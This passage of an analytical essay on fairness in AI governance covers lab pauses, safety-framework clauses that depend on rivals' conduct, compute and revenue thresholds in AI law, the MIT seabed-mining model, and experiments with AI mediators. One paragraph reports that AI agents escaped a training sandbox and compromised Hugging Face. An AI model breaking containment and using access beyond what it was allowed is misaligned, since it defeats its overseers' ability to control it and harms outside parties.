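Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to work on the next one, while the law it wants would require everybody to wait 60 to 90 days. The company has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

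One could object that if safety needs 60 days, a company should wait that long whether or not its competitors do. Amodei argues for coordination because a company that waits alone loses its lead to others, and if they are less careful, the world may end up no safer. This argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the others are less careful, and a company should not be trusted to make that judgement about its rivals alone. Anthropic's share price rose by about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, which is weak evidence that investors did not regard the wait as ruinous.

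OpenAI can point to its own sacrifices. Altman and Brockman wrote that it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". By Constantin's account, the pause came after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported a partial pause after OpenAI agents broke out of their environment and compromised Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Under the contribution rule, OpenAI should bear the burden of its own agents' conduct anyway, just as a factory that stops to repair its own leak is not doing its neighbours a favour. The pause was still the right thing to do, and some companies might have skipped it.

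Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote on 6 September that no lab could responsibly keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra three days earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. A chief scientist does not decide alone what a company releases, and he was describing a collective problem. But OpenAI and its rivals were in the same position as the large fishers who wanted a smaller catch and landed a big one.

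### Clauses that depend on rivals

Several companies have made promises in their safety frameworks that depend on what their competitors do. These frameworks set out which safeguards a dangerous model needs before release. Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind wrote in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on" whether other developers adopt similar ones.

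Anthropic's October 2024 policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protection. The February 2026 version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry.

These clauses rest on two ideas. One is reciprocity, since it seems unfair for a careful company to lose customers to a careless one. The other is that restraint achieves less once a rival has given it up. Suppose one poorly protected model creates a 2% yearly chance of a disaster, and a second raises the chance to 2.5%. A developer that keeps its safeguards prevents two percentage points of risk if no such model exists, but only half a point, for the same sacrifice, if one is already on sale. This reasoning is sound for each company individually, but if the second company drops its safeguards too, the yearly risk reaches the full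 2.5%.

The weakness is that each company decides for itself whether its rivals have fallen short. It may judge them too harshly, much as people in the climate survey saw more self-interest in other blocs' positions than in their own. Suppose two developers have identical safeguards, worth 100 on some scale, and in each round both underrate the other's by 10% and lower their own to match. Both would be at 90 after one round, 81 after two and 59 after five, although neither meant to be less careful than the other. This can happen even without bias, because rivals keep many of their safeguards secret and a company may be guessing.

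OpenAI added conditions that address part of the problem. It promised to confirm rigorously that the risks had really changed, announce any adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The public announcement is the most useful condition because the accused competitor can respond to it. The promise to stay more protective doesn't stop the slide described above, because a company that underrates its rival's safeguards can let its own fall well below them while sincerely believing it is still ahead.

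Outside evaluators could make the comparison instead of the companies. Under the September plan, each company would admit evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. If the same evaluators worked inside several companies and published a common rating, a clause could refer to that rating instead of the company's own opinion. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, but the clauses quoted here leave the judgement to the developer.

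### Size thresholds in safety law

A law that imposes the same requirements on all companies can spare them from watching each other, but lawmakers still have to decide which companies are big enough to be covered. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets two thresholds, and the European Union sets a lower one.

| Law | Who is above the line | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
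| California, all frontier developers | Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Publish a report with each new model and report serious incidents |
| California, large frontier developers | Those whose revenue, with affiliates, also exceeded $500 million in the previous year | Publish and follow a safety framework, and assess catastrophic risks |
| European Union | Anyone whose model took more than 10²⁵ calculations, unless the developer shows that it poses no systemic risk | Assess and reduce the model's large-scale risks |

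The compute line works like the contribution rule, because models trained with more compute tend to create more risk. The revenue line works like the ability-to-pay rule. Combining them spares start-ups the heavier paperwork but produces some odd results. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024 by the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by mid-2025 without selling a product. It would not be a "large" developer until it had revenue from customers, however powerful a model it trained. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 falls below even the European compute line.

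Large companies that favoured rules have mostly wanted high thresholds. In 2023 Altman, Brockman and Sutskever of OpenAI wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that an international agency should oversee the most powerful systems. The Decoder reported that they wanted models below a significant capability threshold to be exempt from regulation, so that attention stayed on the most powerful ones. OpenAI was the clear leader then, so the rule would have applied to it first, which suggests the proposal was sincere. But a licence that only the biggest companies can afford may also protect them from newcomers, which was the usual criticism.

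Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. It argued that without a legal duty, companies would be tempted to cut back their safety work to compete, and it called the law's compute threshold an acceptable starting point that might miss some powerful models. Because Anthropic already published a safety framework, the law burdened it less than a competitor without one. The argument is still good, and it applies equally to Anthropic, whose own policy lets it do less safety work when others do less.

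Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with many AI start-ups in its portfolio, praised the parts of SB 53 that took account of start-ups but objected to any regulation of how companies develop AI, arguing that it entrenches the biggest companies. This position would move the burden from developers to people who misuse their models. That is plausible for a chatbot that gives bad tax advice, but it works poorly for a model that can help design a weapon, because the harm is done by the time somebody misuses it. SB 53 also addresses much of the complaint about start-ups by exempting small companies from its heaviest duties, although a start-up that trained a frontier model would still have to report incidents.

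Developers of open models objected to a different part of an earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Meta, which then let people download its models, argued that a developer cannot answer for what strangers do with a model after changing it. European law accepts a version of this argument and excuses open models from some paperwork, unless they pose systemic risk. Meta is right that developers cannot control what strangers do with a downloaded model, and this is also the strongest reason for strict checks before release, because nobody can recall the model. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the European code of practice, which explains how developers can meet their legal duties, saying that the code went far beyond the law. Mistral, a much smaller French company that also publishes open models, signed it.

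The governor objected that SB 1047's size threshold might give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, more specialised models could prove just as dangerous. Reinforcement learning strengthens this concern because developers can now add a great deal of capability after pretraining. Unlike a perplexity limit, California's threshold takes this later training into account by counting its compute. But it would still miss a developer that reached the same capability with a tenth of the compute.

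## Neutral models and mediators

When OpenAI and Anthropic argued over perplexity, each relied on figures from its own laboratory. Negotiators can instead let an outsider do the calculations. At the United Nations' Law of the Sea conference (1973–1982), a computer model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology helped rich and poor countries narrow a dispute over payments for deep-sea mining.

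### What a miner should pay

Rock nodules on the deep ocean floor contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. In 1970 the UN General Assembly declared the seabed beyond national waters the "common heritage of mankind", but only companies from a few industrialised countries could hope to mine it. The UN Conference on the Law of the Sea had to decide what those companies would pay to the new International Seabed Authority.

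Developing countries argued that miners would be using everybody's property and should start paying when they signed a contract. Industrialised countries replied that early payments would burden an unproven industry. Several added that the Authority could claim a share only of the profit from mining itself, because national governments taxed the transport, refining and sale of the metals. The Soviet Union objected to paying any fee for the right to mine, arguing that a state is part of mankind and so already has that right.

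In a United Nations memorandum of May 1978, Tommy Koh, the Singaporean ambassador who chaired the talks on payments, worked out what each rival offer would come to in dollars for one mine over 20 years. By his figures, the mine would cost $560 million to develop and $100 million a year to run, and would sell $260 million of metal a year. That leaves a profit of $2.64 billion over that period, before tax and any payment to the Authority.

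| Proposal | Paid to the Authority | Share of the mine's profit |
|---|---|---|
| India | $1,600 million | 61% |
| Norway | $1,050 million | 40% |
| Soviet Union | $390 million | 15% |
| United States | $355 million | 13% |
| Japan | $240 million | 9% |
| European Community | $151 million | 6% |

Much of the gap between India and the European Community came from a disagreement over how much of the mine's profit should be shared. In an early year the mine would make $104 million after running costs and a tenth of its development costs. India wanted half of that, or $52 million, on top of a charge on sales. The Europeans treated only a fifth of it, about $21 million, as profit from mining, and offered between 10% and 58% of that fifth. Some delegations suggested setting the fraction by how much of the investment went into mining. Others objected that this gave the nodules little or no value.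 Koh saw no agreed criterion and left the fraction to bargaining.

### What the MIT model calculated

Koh's cost and sales figures came from the MIT model, which a team under J. D. Nyhart, a professor of management and ocean engineering, had built to study the economics of deep-sea mining. The model followed one project through five years of preparation and 25 years of production. For any set of payment terms, it calculated the Authority's income and the miner's *internal rate of return*, which is the yearly interest rate the investment in effect earns.

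The miner's rate of return depends on when it pays as well as how much. India's proposal included a lump sum of $60 million at signing, five years before any metal reached the market. For a company that wants to earn 15% a year, that is as costly as paying $121 million when production begins.

Later in 1978 a Norwegian delegate told the conference what after-tax returns the model calculated for an American-taxed miner under several proposals.

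| Proposal | Paid to the Authority | Miner's yearly return |
|---|---|---|
| India | $1,772 million | 6.68% |
| Norway, first version | $1,280 million | 14.46% |
| Norway, last version, with profit-sharing | $981 million | 15.3% |
| Norway, last version, charge on sales only | $702 million | 15.3% |

India's plan would have raised 38% more than Norway's first version but cut the miner's return by more than half. The last two rows differ by $279 million but leave the miner equally well off, because a charge on sales comes earlier than a share of profits. The Authority also receives a charge on sales whether or not the mine makes money. In another dispute, the Soviet Union wanted to pay a charge on sales, while the Americans, Europeans and Japanese wanted a smaller charge plus a share of profits. Because the conference had a way to compare the two, it could offer both and let the miner choose.

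### Why delegates trusted it

The MIT team had not built the model to defend any delegation's offer, although American federal money supported the research. The conference's financial experts agreed that it was the best study available but disputed its assumptions. For example, several delegations said that nodules contained about 2.4% metal, not 2.8%. That change alone would reduce sales by a seventh and the $104 million by more than a third.

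Delegates could also test their own ideas. The Norwegian delegate travelled to MIT, ran several alternatives and came back praising the team's "integrity and scientific impartiality". Quaker and Methodist groups organised seminars where other delegates could question the modellers.

*The computer as mediator* (Sebenius, 1982) explains that a seemingly independent and credible model also lets adversaries be "convinced" to leave a position without "conceding" to an opponent. For example, an Indian delegate who could not give way to the United States could still change his mind about how much a mine would earn.

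The best-known version of the story is in *Getting to Yes*, the negotiation manual by Roger Fisher and William Ury. They write that India agreed to reconsider its lump sum after the model showed that it would make mining almost impossible. The American delegates, who had got most of their information from mining companies, learned from the model that a company could afford some initial fee.

The treaty's final terms fit this account fairly well. They contained no $60 million payment, but miners would owe $1 million a year from the start of the contract. A miner could then choose to pay 5% of sales for ten years and 12% afterwards. On the 1978 figures, this would give the Authority about $442 million over 20 years, or 17% of the mine's profit. That is more than the Americans, Europeans or Soviets had offered, but far closer to their offers than to India's. For the disputed fraction, delegates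 used the share of investment that went into mining, as some had proposed, with a minimum of 25% for most mines.

The model therefore seems to have corrected beliefs about what miners could afford, much as listing weaknesses corrected guesses about the judge's award in the accident experiment. The parties still had to bargain over which profits belonged to mankind.

The model's effect remains uncertain because nobody can rerun the conference without it. The main accounts also come from people close to it. Sebenius had worked for the American delegation, and Nyhart and Samarasan (1987), in *The Elements of Negotiation Management*, credit the model with helping to bring about consensus. Koh, a skilful chairman, may deserve more of the credit.

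### What became of the deal

The payment terms were not enough to save the agreement. After Ronald Reagan became president in 1981, the United States reviewed the whole draft and objected to limits on production, forced transfer of technology and its lack of control over the Authority's decisions. Multinational Monitor (1982) reported that 130 countries voted for the treaty, 17 abstained, and four, led by the United States, voted against. Braeuninger and Koenig (2000) attribute the main industrialised countries' opposition to the proposed decision-making rules. Sebenius had warned that a model may be irrelevant where negotiators' basic values clash.

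In 1994 a further agreement rewrote the seabed rules to win over the industrialised countries, though the United States still did not join. It cancelled the detailed payment terms, so the figures that delegates had worked out with the model's help never applied to anyone. The agreement instead required a system of payments "fair both to the contractor and to the Authority", with rates similar to those for mines on land.

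The Authority later went back to MIT for a new model. The slides in MIT's *Financial Model November 2022* (2022) list criteria for "FAIR" revenue sharing, such as meeting the Authority's revenue targets and staying within the norms of land-based mining. A rule based on those norms is not neutral either, because it carries over whatever terms governments and mining companies have negotiated for mining on land.

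*Financial Regimes for Polymetallic Nodule Mining* (Kirchain, Field and Roth, 2022) compared four rival models, from the African Group of countries, a Chinese university, the German economics ministry and MIT. In the African model, miners earned a yearly return of 27% under a royalty of 2%, rising to 4% after eight years. In the Chinese model, they earned 17% under a royalty that stayed at 2%. The African Group was asking for higher payments from miners, and China sponsors several of the organisations that hold exploration contracts, so each result suited the side that produced it.

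All four models used the same method and mine size, but they differed in 21 significant ways, including metal prices, construction costs and running costs. These differences changed the results a great deal, and DSM Observer's *Trying to Grasp the Financial Model* (2019) concluded that such unknowns matter far more than the exact royalty rate. Someone who wants a high royalty therefore does better to argue for optimistic assumptions about metal prices than to appeal to fairness.

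Outside scoring of climate pledges has the same difficulty, since the choice of start date can decide who looks fair. For seabed mining, at least some of the disputed inputs are predictions that will eventually prove right or wrong. Making a model public also helps. Of the four models, only MIT's was available for others to run, so Kirchain and colleagues had to question the other teams and build imitations of their models.

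Publishing the model has not produced a deal, though. In January 2023 the African Group invited mining contractors to talks that MIT also attended, according to the International Seabed Authority's *Revised contractor response to AG submissions on payment regime* (2023). Two years later the rules for commercial mining were still unfinished. In March 2025 the American arm of a mining company said it would bypass the Authority by seeking permits from the US government under a 1980 law, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 17–28 March 2025* (2025). The next month President Trump ordered agencies to speed up such permits. A party that can mine without the Authority has little reason to accept any calculation of what it owes.

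### AI as the mediator

Unlike the MIT model, a language model can read what each side writes and draft a text for both. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler and colleagues, 2024) reports the first large test, which Google DeepMind ran with 5,734 people in Britain, mostly in groups of about five. Each member wrote an opinion on a public question, such as whether to lower the voting age. The AI drafted several group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and put forward the one with the broadest predicted support. Members criticised it, and the AI wrote a revised version.

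Participants preferred the AI's statements 56% of the time over those written by human mediators, who were other participants, not professionals. Outside judges also rated the AI's statements clearer and less biased, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points. The results were replicated in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the population.

But these groups had nothing to divide, and people can endorse a balanced paragraph about the voting age without losing anything. Negotiators can also agree on a text that leaves the division open, as governments did in the 1992 climate convention. A mediator that aims for wide endorsement may tend to produce such texts.

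Hale and Gratch (2026) studied something closer to bargaining in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*. In their experiment, 164 Americans played online sellers in a dispute with a buyer who said they had been sent the wrong basketball jersey. The two sides had to settle the refund, the hostile reviews they had posted about each other, and any apologies. Each seller first divided 100 points among these issues according to how much each one mattered to them, and could earn a bonus of up to $3, depending on how well the deal met those priorities. Sellers who walked away got no bonus. Some disputes had an AI mediator, some had a human mediator recruited online, and some had none.

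| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without a deal | Chances to intervene used to suggest a trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47.3% | 38% |
| None | 59 | 54.2% | – |
| Human | 50 | 58.0% | 7% |

The differences in failed deals could easily be due to chance. Reliably detecting a true gap of seven points would take around 800 disputes in each group. The AI did calm people down. Sellers' negative emotion, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.24 just before its messages to 0.18 just after, while the human mediators made no significant difference. Another language model scored the emotions, and its scores matched human judgments moderately well for anger but not at all for fear.

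The AI mediator also seemed to help most when the two sides cared about different things. For example, a seller who mainly wants a bad review removed can give a refund to a buyer who mainly wants the money. In such disputes, the two sides scored more points in total with the AI than with a human mediator, though the evidence is marginal (p = 0.056).

The buyer in every dispute was itself an AI, with fixed priorities and instructions to act the part. The results may not apply to disputes between two angry people, and Hale and Gratch add that trained mediators might do better than their novices. They also did not ask anybody what outcome would be fair, so the experiment did not test whether a mediator reduces self-serving judgments. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) replaces all the participants, including the disputants, with AI agents, which makes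 it easy to compare mediation methods but cannot show how somebody with money at stake would react.

*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) uses AI earlier, to help each person prepare for a difficult conversation with a roommate by clarifying interests and examining assumptions. This may suit self-serving claims better than mediation during the negotiation. An AI could privately ask each delegation to identify the weaknesses in its own case, the exercise that worked in the accident experiment.

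### What a mediator would know, and who built it

Hale and Gratch gave their mediators both sides' priorities, which real parties usually hide. In 1987, Nyhart and Samarasan described a computer program that addressed this problem by taking each side's limits in confidence. Suppose Belmar would accept as little as 220 units of compute and Ardia would let it have up to 260. The program could report that a deal is possible without revealing either number.

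The weakness is that both sides have a reason to misreport. If Belmar claims to need 250 units and Ardia claims it can spare only 240, the program reports that there is no room for a deal, although there is. Nyhart and Samarasan called attempts at manipulation perhaps inevitable. A report from the Toda Peace Institute applies a modern version of the idea to a simulated climate negotiation, in which an algorithm uses the parties' private preferences to find packages that would leave them better off.

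Using an AI company's language model as a mediator adds a conflict of interest. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would all gain or lose from a limit on compute, and each could in principle shape how its model describes such a limit. Bias could also arise unintentionally, since a model trained largely on English text may favour American arguments. A Chinese model has to satisfy Chinese censors. Confidentiality is also a problem, because a government is unlikely to disclose the minimum terms it would accept to a model hosted in a rival country.

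Parties could reduce these risks by using a model whose parameters both can download, and running it on machines that both control. They could also test the mediator beforehand with the method from the American and Chinese slider experiment, giving it the same dispute with the countries' names shown, hidden and swapped. If its proposals change with the names, it is biased. Passing the test would show that it applies the same idea of a fair split to both sides, but not that the idea is right.

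### Two scientific assessments of AI

AI negotiators' closest equivalent to the MIT study is a pair of international reviews of the evidence. The International AI Safety Report grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it. More than 100 experts contribute, and some 30 countries and several international organisations nominate its advisory panel. Editions appeared in January 2025 and February 2026.

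The United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. They serve as individuals, and no more than two may share a nationality. The panel issued its first report that summer, in time for the Global Dialogue in Geneva. Its task is to summarise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts without prescribing policy.

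Some measurements in such reviews bear on fairness claims. The 2026 safety report estimated that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week. More than half the population did in some countries, but probably less than 10% did in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A government that claims a larger share based on need can cite these rates. Negotiators can use estimates of how fast training compute is growing to choose a baseline date for a cap, and evidence about which capabilities make misuse easier to decide which developers should bear a safety burden.

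The reviews are much less useful for deciding how to divide compute, benefits and burdens. Neither provides an agreed count of each country's compute or a common unit for safety burdens. The first edition of the safety report had a section on the gap between countries in AI research and development, but the second edition dropped that section when it narrowed its subject to emerging risks. The UN panel covers only non-military AI, so it cannot assess the security argument Washington uses to justify its chip controls.

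Governments also cannot enter a proposal into either review and see what they would lose under it, as the Norwegian delegate could with the MIT model. A comparable tool for compute would let anyone enter a cap, an allocation rule, a unit and a start date and see each country's share. It would not settle which rule to use, but it would quickly expose a government that exaggerated its losses under one.

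The two reviews differ in who took part. Spector (1992), in *International Environmental Negotiation*, notes that very few scientists from developing countries joined the research exercises that accompanied the ozone talks, and that environmental research was concentrated in the North. The UN panel's broad membership partly addresses that problem, and it should make it harder for poorer countries to dismiss the findings as a rich country's advocacy.

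The same breadth may not impress the United States, which has the most compute. It and Paraguay cast the only two votes against the panel's members, while 117 countries voted in favour. The United States also declined to back the 2026 safety report, *Time* magazine reported, although it had backed the first. American officials can ignore the findings with little consequence, because other countries need American chips more than the United States needs their approval. American officials and companies also hold much of the private data that a better estimate would require.
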